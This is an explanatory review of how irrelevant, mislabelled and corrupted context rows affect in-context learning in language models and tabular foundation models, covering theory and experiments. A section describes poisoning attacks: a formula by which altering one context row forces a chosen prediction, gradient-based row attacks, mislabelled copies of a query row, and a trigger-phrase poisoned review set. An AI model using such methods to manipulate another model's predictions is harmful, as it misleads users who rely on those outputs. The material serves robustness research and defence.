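# How distractor and noisy rows in the context degrade in-context learning, and what limits the damage

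## What context rows do, and the ways they can be bad

In-context learning means getting a prediction from a trained model by placing labelled examples in its input alongside the new case. The model's weights, which were set in training, stay the same, and only the input changes from one task to the next. Large language models can learn this way from examples in a prompt, and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, learn from the rows of a new table. In practice, some examples are irrelevant to the new case, some have the wrong label, and some contain garbled values. Any of these can make the prediction less accurate.

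In a small example, a lender with four past customers wants to know whether a new applicant will repay. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Row | Income | Debt | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 40 | 31 | no |
| Customer 2 | 45 | 28 | no |
| Customer 3 | 44 | 6 | yes |
| Customer 4 | 38 | 5 | yes |
| Applicant | 42 | 29 | ? |

The four labelled rows are the context. Each is called a context row, or also a demonstration when it is in a language model's prompt. The applicant is the query row. Customers 1 and 2 had nearly the same income and debt as the applicant and neither repaid, so "no" is the sensible prediction. These two customers' rows are evidence rows, which are context rows that someone judges informative for the query row, usually because they resemble it.

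The query row has features x, and the context is C = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. The predictor is a function of both, ŷ = f(x, C). Many models output a probability for each possible label, so Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the predictor as a distribution, q(y | x, C). A conventional classifier also depends on its examples, but it learns from them in a training run that ends before the first query arrives. In-context learning has no training run on the context rows, so if the lender deletes customer 2, the next prediction reflects the change.

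Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a tabular foundation model whose final step shows what each context row contributes to a prediction. The model compares a vector for the query row with a vector for each context row and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. The probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four customers get weights of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The probability of "yes" is then 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the model predicts "no".

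### Two families of predictor

A language model receives the table as text. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) describes a typical method, joining each column name to its value so that customer 1 becomes "income: 40, debt: 31, repaid: no". The prompt lists the customers in this form, then the applicant's row, ending at "repaid:", and the model supplies the next word. Pretraining on ordinary text has already linked heavy debt with missed payments, so the model may lean towards "no" even without any customers in the prompt.

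Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much such prior knowledge helps. They gave five language models between 0 and 100 examples from each of 20 scientific datasets, with and without the column names. They scored the numerical predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the mean and negative for anything worse. The names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. When the researchers attached the same names to the wrong columns, the gain at five examples shrank to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field did slightly worse than no names. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, found a similar dependence in classification without any examples. Four language models lost a good deal of accuracy on two public datasets when the prompt left out the feature names and the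 task description.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues bears more directly on bad rows, because the examples contradicted what the names suggested. The tasks came from physical formulas with two inputs, such as the width and depth of a beam, and the researchers replaced some or all of the five examples with ones in which the two inputs had swapped roles. A score of +1 meant that predictions followed the real formula, and −1 that they followed the swapped one. With all five examples swapped, the median score was −0.86 under neutral names but only −0.24 under the real ones. Prior knowledge therefore makes a language model less sensitive to misleading examples, and presumably also to true examples that happen to be surprising. The size of this effect varied widely between models. On a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the examples have none), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2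 scored 0.04. These figures don't estimate resistance to random label noise, because the swapped examples all agreed with one another, unlike scattered labelling errors.

The order of demonstrations also affects accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) arranged ten sets of demonstrations per task in ten orders each and tested them on 15 models, none larger than 27 billion parameters apart from GPT-5-nano, whose size is not public. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set, compared with 2.3 points across different sets in the same order. Inserting a bad demonstration also shifts the position of the others, so a two-point drop under a single ordering could come from the shift alone.

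A tabular foundation model receives numbers, with categories coded as numbers, and usually no column names. Its prediction rule comes from artificial tables. A program draws a random data-generating process, produces a table from it and hides some of the labels, and the network learns to predict the hidden labels from the remaining rows. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, put the number of such tables at about 130 million for the version of TabPFN they studied. This training pushes the network towards what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

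p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C) dφ

Here φ stands for one data-generating process. The formula averages the predictions of every process the program could have drawn, weighting each by its probability given the context. The network approximates this average in a single pass, without computing the integral. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), how well such a model works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the artificial ones.

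The condition applies to bad rows too. The generator behind TabICLv2 leaves some underlying variables out of the finished table, so rows with similar features can have different labels, and a network trained on such tables should learn to tolerate some disagreement. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), pretraining for later TabPFN versions also included missing values, uninformative features and outliers. This exposes the network to odd feature values but doesn't ensure that it can handle wrong labels.

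Some tabular models train on real tables, and some use text as well as numbers. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) further pretrained TabPFN on real data, and an older model, TabDPT, was trained only on real tables. The model in *ConTextTab* (2025) uses column names, although replacing them with names like "col1" and "col2" lowered its accuracy by only about 1% and its R² by only about 2%. The Plus version of Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) processes text columns directly.

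Row order is not a problem for TabPFN, because its attention layers treat the rows as an unordered set (*MultiModalPFN*, 2026). Column order can still matter in some newer designs. For example, TabICLv2 encodes each column together with two others at fixed distances from it, and averages its predictions over several shuffled column orders.

The two families also work at different scales. TabPFN-3.5 supports a million context rows, while the prompts in Ma and colleagues' study stopped at 100. One bad row is an eighth of the evidence in a prompt with eight demonstrations, but a negligible share of a million rows unless the model gives it a large weight. Language models tend to lead when rows are very scarce and prior knowledge matters most. On nine classification datasets, Qu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of TabICLv2 with 8 labelled rows (53.6% against 51.5% accuracy) and behind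 it with 64 (60.6% against 65.9%). The lead can last longer with real column names. In Ma and colleagues' study, the language models were well ahead of TabPFN and two tree-based methods at five examples, and roughly level with them at 100.

### Distractor, mislabelled and corrupted rows

The lender's table can go wrong in three ways, each of which takes only one extra row.

| Added row | Income | Debt | Repaid | What is the matter with it |
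|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor row | 310 | 0 | yes | A true record of a very different customer |
| Mislabelled row | 41 | 30 | yes | The customer did not in fact repay |
| Corrupted row | 7 | 212 | no | The label is genuine, the features are random numbers |

A distractor row has real feature values and a correct label but carries little or no information about the query row. Whether a row is a distractor depends on the query. The customer with an income of 310, for example, would be good evidence for another rich applicant. A mislabelled row has real feature values and a wrong label. A corrupted row has scrambled or random feature values. Mislabelled and corrupted rows contain an error whatever the query, so the term "noisy row" is best kept for those two.

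With the invented weights, the three rows can affect the prediction very differently. The four customers have weights of 8, 7, 3 and 2 parts out of 20, and the probability of "yes" is 5/20, or 0.25. Adding the distractor row with 1 part raises it to 6/21, or 0.29. The mislabelled row looks almost exactly like the applicant, so it gets 8 parts, as many as customer 1. Adding it instead raises the probability to 13/28, or 0.46, and a second row like it would reverse the prediction (21/36, or 0.58). Adding only the corrupted row, with 1 part, lowers the probability to 0.24, which is the right direction only by luck. If that row had come from a customer who did repay, and its random features had landed near the applicant's, it would have had the same effect as the mislabelled row. Real models are more complicated because context rows also influence one another's vectors, and a new row can change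 the weights of the old ones.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, isolated the effect of the label in real models. On 30 datasets, the study replaced one context row with an exact copy of the query row's features and varied only the label. The wrong label overturned on average 53% of TabICLv2's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's, while the true label overturned almost none.

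Researchers use "noise" for all of these things. Zhang and colleagues use it for wrong labels, other authors use it for random feature values, and *TabSieve* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for context rows that are merely dissimilar to the query row, which makes them distractor rows. A finding about one kind is weak evidence about another, because each does harm in a different way. The distractor row is accurate and may even help a model learn that low debt goes with repayment, but it takes weight from better rows. The mislabelled row is dangerous because it resembles the query row. The remedies differ too, since keeping only the customers most similar to the applicant would drop the distractor row but keep the mislabelled one.

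### Measures of damage

Accuracy is the share of query rows for which the model predicts the right label. It doesn't measure confidence, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.46 in the lender's example would not change it.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked positive row gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

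Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label. A lower loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. If the applicant fails to repay, the single mislabelled row raises the loss on that prediction from 0.29 to 0.62.

Normalised mean absolute error (NMAE) is used for numerical targets. It is the average size of the error divided by some measure of the target's scale, so that errors on house prices and temperatures can be averaged together. Studies can use different measures of scale, and raw NMAE values are comparable only when the measure is the same.

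The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison. On the binary datasets of TALENT, a large benchmark of real tables, Qu and colleagues found TabICLv2 about level with RealTabPFN-2.5 in accuracy (average ranks of 4.98 and 4.82, where lower is better) but clearly ahead in log loss (2.83 against 3.78). Similarly, a noise experiment that reports only accuracy can miss damage that shows up in log loss.

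### Random labels and wrong labels

Studies of mislabelled rows also count them differently. Zhang and colleagues define the noise level ρ as the probability that a label differs from the true one. Qu and colleagues instead replaced between 0 and 50% of the training labels in six binary datasets with random ones. The two percentages are on different scales, because a fair random label on a two-class task is right half the time. Replacing a share r of the labels therefore makes only

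ρ = r × ½ = r/2

of them wrong. In a table of 1,000 rows, "50% random labels" means 500 replaced labels, of which about 250 are wrong and 250 are right by chance. That is a noise level of 25%. Zhang and colleagues' highest level, ρ = 0.4, would take 80% random replacement, far beyond the end of Qu and colleagues' range. Flipping 50% of the labels, by contrast, would leave nothing to learn from.

Random replacement also affects accuracy and log loss differently. Suppose a fraction r of the labels is replaced with "yes" or "no" at equal odds. If a row's true probability of "yes" is η, the probability of seeing "yes" in the altered table is (1 − r)η + r/2. For r = 0.5, a true 0.9 becomes 0.70. The value stays on the same side of one half, so a model with plenty of rows can still choose the more likely label, but its probabilities move towards 0.5 and its log loss gets worse.

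The factor of one half applies only when there are two classes and the random labels are split evenly between them. With ten classes and uniform random labels, replacing 50% makes 45% wrong. If the random labels instead follow the class frequencies, a table in which 90% of customers repaid will have only 9% wrong labels at r = 0.5. The formula also gives an average, and a short prompt can differ a lot from it. Replacing four of eight labels with fair random ones makes two wrong on average, but in one prompt out of sixteen all four will be right, leaving no errors in the prompt.

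## What theory and small trained models predict

The weighted vote in the lender's example is also where much of the theory about bad context rows begins. Most language models and tabular foundation models are transformers, which are networks of attention layers. An attention layer gives each context row a score sᵢ for how well it matches the query row, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

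wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

As in the lender's example, the weights of the rows with the same label add up to that label's share of the vote. When the target is a number, the prediction is the weighted average of the labels.

The last step of TabPFN-3 is a vote of this kind, but many layers come before it. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that forcing one layer of TabICLv2, or two neighbouring layers, to weight all rows equally lowered accuracy by only a few points on average. A one-layer calculation can therefore show how a kind of damage arises, but not how large it will be in a full model.

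### Dilution by distractor rows

Suppose that four informative rows have a score of 3 and carry the correct label, and that n distractor rows have a score of 0. Before normalisation, each informative row has a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and each distractor row has a weight of 1. If the distractor rows' labels split evenly between two classes, the correct label's share of the vote is

(80.3 + n/2) / (80.3 + n)

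| Distractor rows | Their labels | Share of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Evenly split | 87% |
| 1,000 | Evenly split | 54% |
| 1,000 | 60% have the label that is wrong for the query row | 44% |

Evenly split distractor rows never change the predicted label, however many there are. They only lower the confidence, which raises the log loss from 0.14 to 0.62 between the first two lines of the table. A 60/40 split is worse because it reverses the prediction once there are 402 distractor rows. Such a split can occur without labelling errors. If 60% of a lender's customers repaid, randomly chosen customers will lean towards "yes", and an applicant who is going to default will get the wrong prediction. Dilution therefore does the most harm to query rows from the rarer class.

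*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) analyses a one-layer classifier that multiplies the vote shares by a constant and then applies a second softmax to get the final probabilities. With a constant of 10, a share of 87% becomes a probability above 99.9%, 54% becomes 68%, and 44% becomes 25%. This step can restore lost confidence, but it can't correct the prediction when the wrong label has the larger share.

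*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where factually correct additions to a prompt can flip the output, and more additions make an error more likely. Deeper models needed more additions before they failed, which a one-layer formula can't explain.

The example also assumes that the scores separate informative rows from distractor rows. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer softmax model whose inputs differ from those in training. If the new inputs lie entirely in directions that training never covered, all rows get the same score, and the model does no better than random guessing on the paper's regression task. In the dilution example with 28 distractor rows, equal scores would cut the correct label's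 share from 87% to 56%. The proof concerns an idealised model with a small set of perpendicular input features, so it doesn't show how often a large pretrained model receives inputs this different from its training data.

### Scaling attention with context length

One way to counter dilution is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of rows n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed a factor of log n. In its translation experiments, this helped significantly when the model was trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, but had no significant effect when the training and test lengths matched.

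*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) uses s log n as the factor instead, where s is a number that each part of the network learns. Suppose s is 1/ln 32, or about 0.29, which leaves the scores in the dilution example unchanged at 32 rows. At 1,004 rows the factor is about 2, so the informative rows' score rises from 3 to 6. If the uninformative rows' votes split evenly, the correct label now gets 81% of the total vote instead of 54%. With a 60/40 split against the correct label, it gets 77% instead of 44%, so the prediction no longer flips.

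However, Nakanishi showed that attention stays on the best row as the context grows only if that row's score leads the others by more than about 1/s. In the example, 1/s is 3.5 and the lead is 3, so the correct share still falls, but slowly, reaching 69% with a million evenly split distractor rows. With a lead of 4, it would rise towards 100%.

The best factor depends on how many rows score close to the top one, according to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026). A factor of log n is right if the top row's lead stays the same as the context grows, but the factor has to grow faster if more rows score just below the top one. Hayase and Karakida tried different powers of log n in Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model, on texts longer than those in its training, and powers between 2 and 2.5 worked best. In a small language model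 that learned its own factor for each length, a power between 0.4 and 0.5 fit best.

TabICLv2 learns a scaling factor that depends on both log n and the query row, instead of using a fixed formula. Qu and colleagues tested it on an artificial task with one informative row and up to 15,000 rows from four other clusters, measuring accuracy on 20 query points close to the informative row. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the learned factor, but fell substantially with Nakanishi's version and collapsed without scaling. On real tables, a model with the learned factor beat one without it about 64% of the time.

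In the artificial test, however, the informative row is labelled correctly. A model that follows one row despite 15,000 others will presumably also follow it when its label is wrong.

### Pooling over mislabelled rows

The usual protection against label errors is to average over several rows. Suppose that a close neighbour's true label matches the query row's label 90% of the time, and that random errors have flipped 20% of the labels. The neighbour's recorded label is right with probability

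0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second term accounts for flips that turn a label that didn't match into one that does. A model that copies its nearest neighbour therefore drops from 90% accuracy to 74%. A majority vote of five such neighbours drops only from about 99% to 89%.

The figures for five neighbours assume the rows are independent, but real rows often are not. If one clerk misread a batch of similar loan files, all five neighbours could be wrong together, and the vote would be no better than a single row.

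Averaging over more rows also brings in rows less like the query row. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of 25 rows whose true labels match the query's only 60% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, each recorded label matches the query's true label 56% of the time, and the majority is right about 73% of the time. That is slightly worse than copying one close neighbour. Widening the attention window averages out label errors but lets in more distractor rows.

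Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that pretraining can find a compromise between the two. They studied a single softmax attention unit pretrained on many regression tasks. Each task has n context rows with labels f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the true function f is no steeper than a limit L and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². The unit has to predict the noise-free value at the query row. Its prediction is the weighted average described above, with a learned multiplier w in the scores. A larger w narrows the window by concentrating the weight on the nearest rows.

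The theorem describes the w that gives the lowest average error in pretraining. Its size depends on

Λ = nL²/σ²

and both the upper and the lower bound on it rise with Λ. More label noise in pretraining therefore leads to a wider window, while more rows or steeper functions lead to a narrower one. The response to noise is weak. For functions made of two linear pieces, w lies between constant multiples of Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With five features, quadrupling the noise variance lowers these bounds by factors of only about 1.2 and 1.5.

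The proof assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and then stretched linearly, that the functions are linear or made of two linear pieces, and that the noise variance lies within a certain range. Simulations with five features agreed with the predicted effects of noise, context size and steepness, including for cosine functions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Because w stays fixed after pretraining, a unit pretrained only on clean tasks will keep its narrow window when the context is noisy. Collins and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent problem for steepness. Units pretrained on cosine functions ten times too steep or ten times too flat did badly on the test functions, whereas a unit pretrained on linear functions of the right steepness did well. A large model with many layers might be able to estimate the noise from the context and widen its window accordingly, but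 this analysis can't settle that because it covers only one layer. It also concerns only numerical errors that cancel out on average, so it doesn't cover class labels that are systematically wrong in one direction.

### Outliers in the context

Much of the other theory replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which is easier to analyse. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the normalisation, so a row's contribution is its label times its similarity to the query row. Changing the multiplier w scales every contribution equally, so the window can't adapt.

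Li, Lu and colleagues (*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, 2026) compared linear attention with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes its input in sequence. A one-layer Mamba amounts to linear attention plus a gate that multiplies each row's contribution by a number between 0 and 1.

In Li and colleagues' data model, each input is a sum of perpendicular patterns. One pattern determines the label and another is irrelevant. Some context rows also contain an outlier pattern, and in training these rows have random labels. In testing, their labels can follow any rule, and the outlier patterns can be new as long as they partly resemble those from training. The query row never contains an outlier pattern. Li and colleagues give the example of a poisoned set of film reviews in which every review that mentions James Bond is labelled positive.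 These rows are a special kind of noisy row because their features distinguish them from clean rows.

Training on such contexts pushes the gate close to zero for rows with an outlier pattern. The theorem guarantees low error if the test outliers are at least as strong as the training ones, the context has enough clean rows, and the expected number of outlier rows is smaller than in training. With contexts of equal length, a model trained with 90% outliers could handle any outlier share below 90%.

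For linear attention without the gate, the guarantee stops at 50% outliers. Near that limit, the number of context rows it requires grows steeply, in proportion to α/(0.5 − α)², where α is the share of outliers. This is about 120 times as large at 49% as at 40%. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so they don't prove that linear attention fails beyond 50%. In the experiments, however, after training with 60% outliers, linear attention had a large error above 50% outliers, while a one-layer Mamba had an error below 1% even with nearly 80%.

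The theorems don't cover softmax attention, which is what most transformers use. Li and colleagues tested it separately in three-layer models, with the outliers at random positions in the context:

| Share of outlier rows | Accuracy, linear attention | Accuracy, softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 95.6% |

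The 50% limit is a poor guide to ordinary transformers. At 50% outliers, Mamba was about level with softmax attention, with an accuracy of 99.7%, but only when the outliers were far from the query row or scattered. When they all came directly before the query row, Mamba's accuracy dropped to 82.7%, while softmax attention stayed at 99.3%. Mamba did worse because its gate also gives more weight to the most recent clean rows, and in this arrangement the clean rows are far from the query. Using this arrangement for the second half of training raised Mamba's accuracy on it to 95.5%.

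The difference was smaller in a test on real film reviews. Each prompt had eight examples, and the phrase "James Bond" marked 25% of them in training and 75% in testing. When the marked examples were at random positions, a three-layer Mamba reached 73.9% accuracy and linear attention reached 70.0%.

All of these models were trained on contexts with recognisable outliers. A large language model may never have had such training, and an ordinary mislabelled row has no distinctive pattern for a gate to detect. The results support training a model on the kind of bad row that will later appear in its context, but they don't show that existing models can detect wrong labels.

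### Small transformers and noisy labels

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested label noise that had no such pattern. They trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression problems with 20 features. The main model had 12 layers and the general design of GPT-2, an early language model. They then added noise to the labels in the context and compared the predictions with the noise-free answers.

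The transformer did about as well with Gaussian noise as without it, up to a noise standard deviation of 0.45. That is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the clean labels (√20, or about 4.5), though Cheng and colleagues call the result notable resilience. When the number of examples was close to the number of features, least squares, the standard method for linear regression, made large errors, while the transformer's accuracy kept improving.

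Two other types of noise hurt the transformer more, making it do worse than the simple baselines and even worse than always predicting zero. Multiplicative noise changes each label by a random percentage, and salt-and-pepper noise shifts a few labels by a fixed amount. Salt-and-pepper noise is the closest of the study's six types to a context with a few mislabelled rows. Its threshold was 0.22, which by the paper's formula means that only about 2.4% of the labels had changed.

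Cheng and colleagues also trained models on noisy labels, with Gaussian noise of up to 1.0. When the test noise was above 0.5, these models clearly outperformed models trained on clean or nearly clean labels. This fits the result of Collins and colleagues, since noise in pretraining should lead to wider averaging. The benefit was smaller in smaller models. On clean contexts, training with heavy noise made little difference to the two larger sizes but noticeably hurt the smallest, which had three layers.

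Training on noisy data therefore seems to protect a model with spare capacity, with little downside. But both the training and test noise were Gaussian, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also protects against other kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues suggest that noisy pretraining text could make large language models robust in the same way, but they didn't test any such models, and numerical noise in regression is very different from wrong class labels in a prompt.

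### One altered row

Deliberately altered rows can do more damage than random noise. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer output any number they choose by altering a single context row.

The reason is that linear attention has no normalisation. After training on linear regression, the model's prediction from M context rows is

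ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢkᵢ

where kᵢ measures the similarity between row i and the query row and can be negative. The attacker takes one row, works out the total r that the other rows contribute, and sets the label to

y = M(y_target − r)/k

Suppose there are 40 rows, the other 39 contribute 2 to the prediction, the altered row has a similarity of 0.5, and the attacker wants a prediction of 10. The altered row has to contribute the remaining 8, so its label must be 40 × 8 / 0.5 = 640. This works for almost any choice of features, because the similarity is almost never exactly zero. The attacker can also keep any nonzero label and change the features instead.

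The proof shows only that this damage is possible. An accidental error would rarely produce a label of 640, and a simple range check would catch it. Softmax weights rule out this particular attack in classification, because a row can't add more to a label's share than its own weight. A mislabelled copy of the query row, as in Alparslan's experiment, still does damage because it gets a large weight.

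Anwar and colleagues also attacked GPT-2-style transformers trained on the same kind of problem, with 20 features and 40 context rows. They used the models' gradients to find the most effective changes. Altering the features of one row was enough to bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target, while altering only labels generally took several rows. The formula for the linear model didn't work as a targeted attack on these transformers, although it made their predictions less accurate. The linear model is therefore an unreliable guide to how larger transformers fail. Adding layers didn't consistently make the transformers more robust, in contrast to the context hijacking results.

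Training on contexts with three attacked rows made models much more resistant to attacks on seven, especially attacks that altered features. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Training against feature attacks reduced accuracy on clean contexts only slightly, while training against label attacks reduced it moderately. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task and that the defence may not carry over to harder ones. A large pretrained model has also learned from far more varied data, and an attacker without access to its gradients would have to find the harmful rows another way.

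Longer contexts made the models more resistant when the number of altered rows was fixed, but not when their share of the context was fixed. Random errors can average out even at a fixed share. In the pooling example, 20% of labels are wrong regardless of the number of rows, yet a majority vote becomes more accurate as it includes more equally close neighbours. An attacker can prevent this averaging by making all the altered rows shift the prediction in the same direction.

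## Experiments that change the labels in language model prompts

Cheng and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues trained transformers that could learn about a new regression function only from the context. A language model that classifies film reviews, by contrast, has already learned from its training text to associate words like "dreary" with bad reviews. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much, if at all, such a model uses the labels in its demonstrations.

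### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) began the dispute by replacing every label in the prompt with a random one. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered the score by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

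Prompts with random labels did much better than prompts without demonstrations, even though random labels carry no information about which inputs belong with which label. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on the multiple-choice tasks. It did worse on classification, where its score dropped by nearly 10%.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations to find the source of the benefit. They ran each model with a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input text most probable. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method,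 but by at most 2 under the channel method. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse.

Demonstrations therefore help partly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly get the match between inputs and labels from pretraining. However, some losses were much larger than the average, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences. Under the direct method, several models were no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

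### Accuracy against the share of correct labels

Three months later, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, challenged the conclusion. They varied the share of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive accuracy is to label errors. Across 17 classification datasets, the overall slope was as high as 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional 1% of wrong labels. At that slope, uniformly random labels on a two-class task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and making every label wrong would lower it by about 31.

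The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the latter on a hate speech dataset. It was below 0.1 mainly on tasks that the model could barely do even with correct labels. Part of the sensitivity came from changes in label balance. When most rows have the same label, flipping labels also changes which label is more common, and the model may simply predict that one. When Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on the imbalanced datasets, the average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 0.308 for GPT-J.

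They also calculated how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

If the three accuracies were 80%, 70% and 60% in that order, the ratio would be 10/20, so half of the benefit would come from correct labels. The ratio and the slope both rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16.

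Differences in method explain much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to labels falls with the channel method, with a more detailed task description in the prompt, or with a correction for the model's general preference for certain label words. They also examined each dataset separately, so averaging didn't hide large losses on some tasks.

### Flipped labels and model size

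Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels on six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored predictions against the true labels, so an accuracy well below 50% meant the model was following the flipped ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If the model had reversed every prediction, its accuracy would have been 9.7%.

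Wrong labels had little effect on the accuracy of small models, and even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing. This apparent robustness has a drawback, because a model that ignores wrong labels may also ignore correct ones. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones.

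*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi et al., 2024) repeated the flipping test with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Flipped labels again affected larger models more easily, both with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow written instructions).

Instruction tuning also affects how models of the same size respond to flipped labels. When Wei and colleagues flipped every label, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The tuned versions were better at learning "foo" and "bar", so they could still learn from labels, but they relied more on a label's ordinary meaning when it had one. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to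 follow flipped labels, even though none of the training labels were flipped.

Ma and colleagues' test with swapped inputs showed that newer models differ just as much, so a model's size or release date is a poor predictor of how it will handle wrong labels.

### Probabilities instead of accuracy

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine text classification tasks. They recorded predictions at every context size, from no demonstrations to as many as fit in the model's context window. Their main measure was the log likelihood of the correct label (log loss with the sign reversed), which can change even when accuracy does not.

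When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood. For the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters), the drop was 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, so the typical probability of the correct label fell to about 60% and 45% of its original value. On one paraphrase task, the drop was only 0.04.

Accuracy often changed less. Among the Falcon models tested on film reviews, only the 40-billion-parameter model had a sizeable drop in accuracy, although the smaller ones also became less certain. The effect of random labels grew with the number of demonstrations, so the 16 in Min and colleagues' prompts were too few to show the full effect.

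The models could also learn a task they can't have seen in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of them and asked the models which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and those models must have learned to match messages to writers from the demonstrations.

Kossen and colleagues disagreed with Wei and colleagues about flipped labels. The models Kossen and colleagues tested could follow flipped labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap had levelled off by the time the prompt was full. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not in longer contexts. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can predict the flipped label more often than not without being fully confident in it. Text-davinci-002's 22.5% also shows that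 pretraining still had some influence.

The position of the wrong labels also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of correctly labelled demonstrations followed by an equally long run with flipped labels, or the reverse. After both runs, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever labelling rule came later. A mislabelled demonstration is therefore likely to do more harm just before the query row than at the start of the prompt, at least in these models.

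### Random errors and consistent errors

Random and flipped labels give a model very different evidence. Suppose that a model starts with odds of a million to one that "positive" and "negative" have their ordinary meanings and not the reverse. Suppose also that each demonstration changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the meaning it fits. These numbers are invented, but they show how the results fit together. After n demonstrations, of which a share e have the wrong label, the odds in favour of the ordinary meanings are

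10⁶ × 1.5^(n(1 − 2e))

If every label is wrong, the reversed meaning becomes more likely after 35 demonstrations. If half are wrong, the correct and wrong labels cancel out, and the odds stay at a million to one in favor of the ordinary meaning. If 20% are wrong, adding demonstrations strengthens the ordinary meaning. The starting odds are high on familiar tasks, so a few wrong labels may not change the predicted class. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the odds start about even, which fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones.

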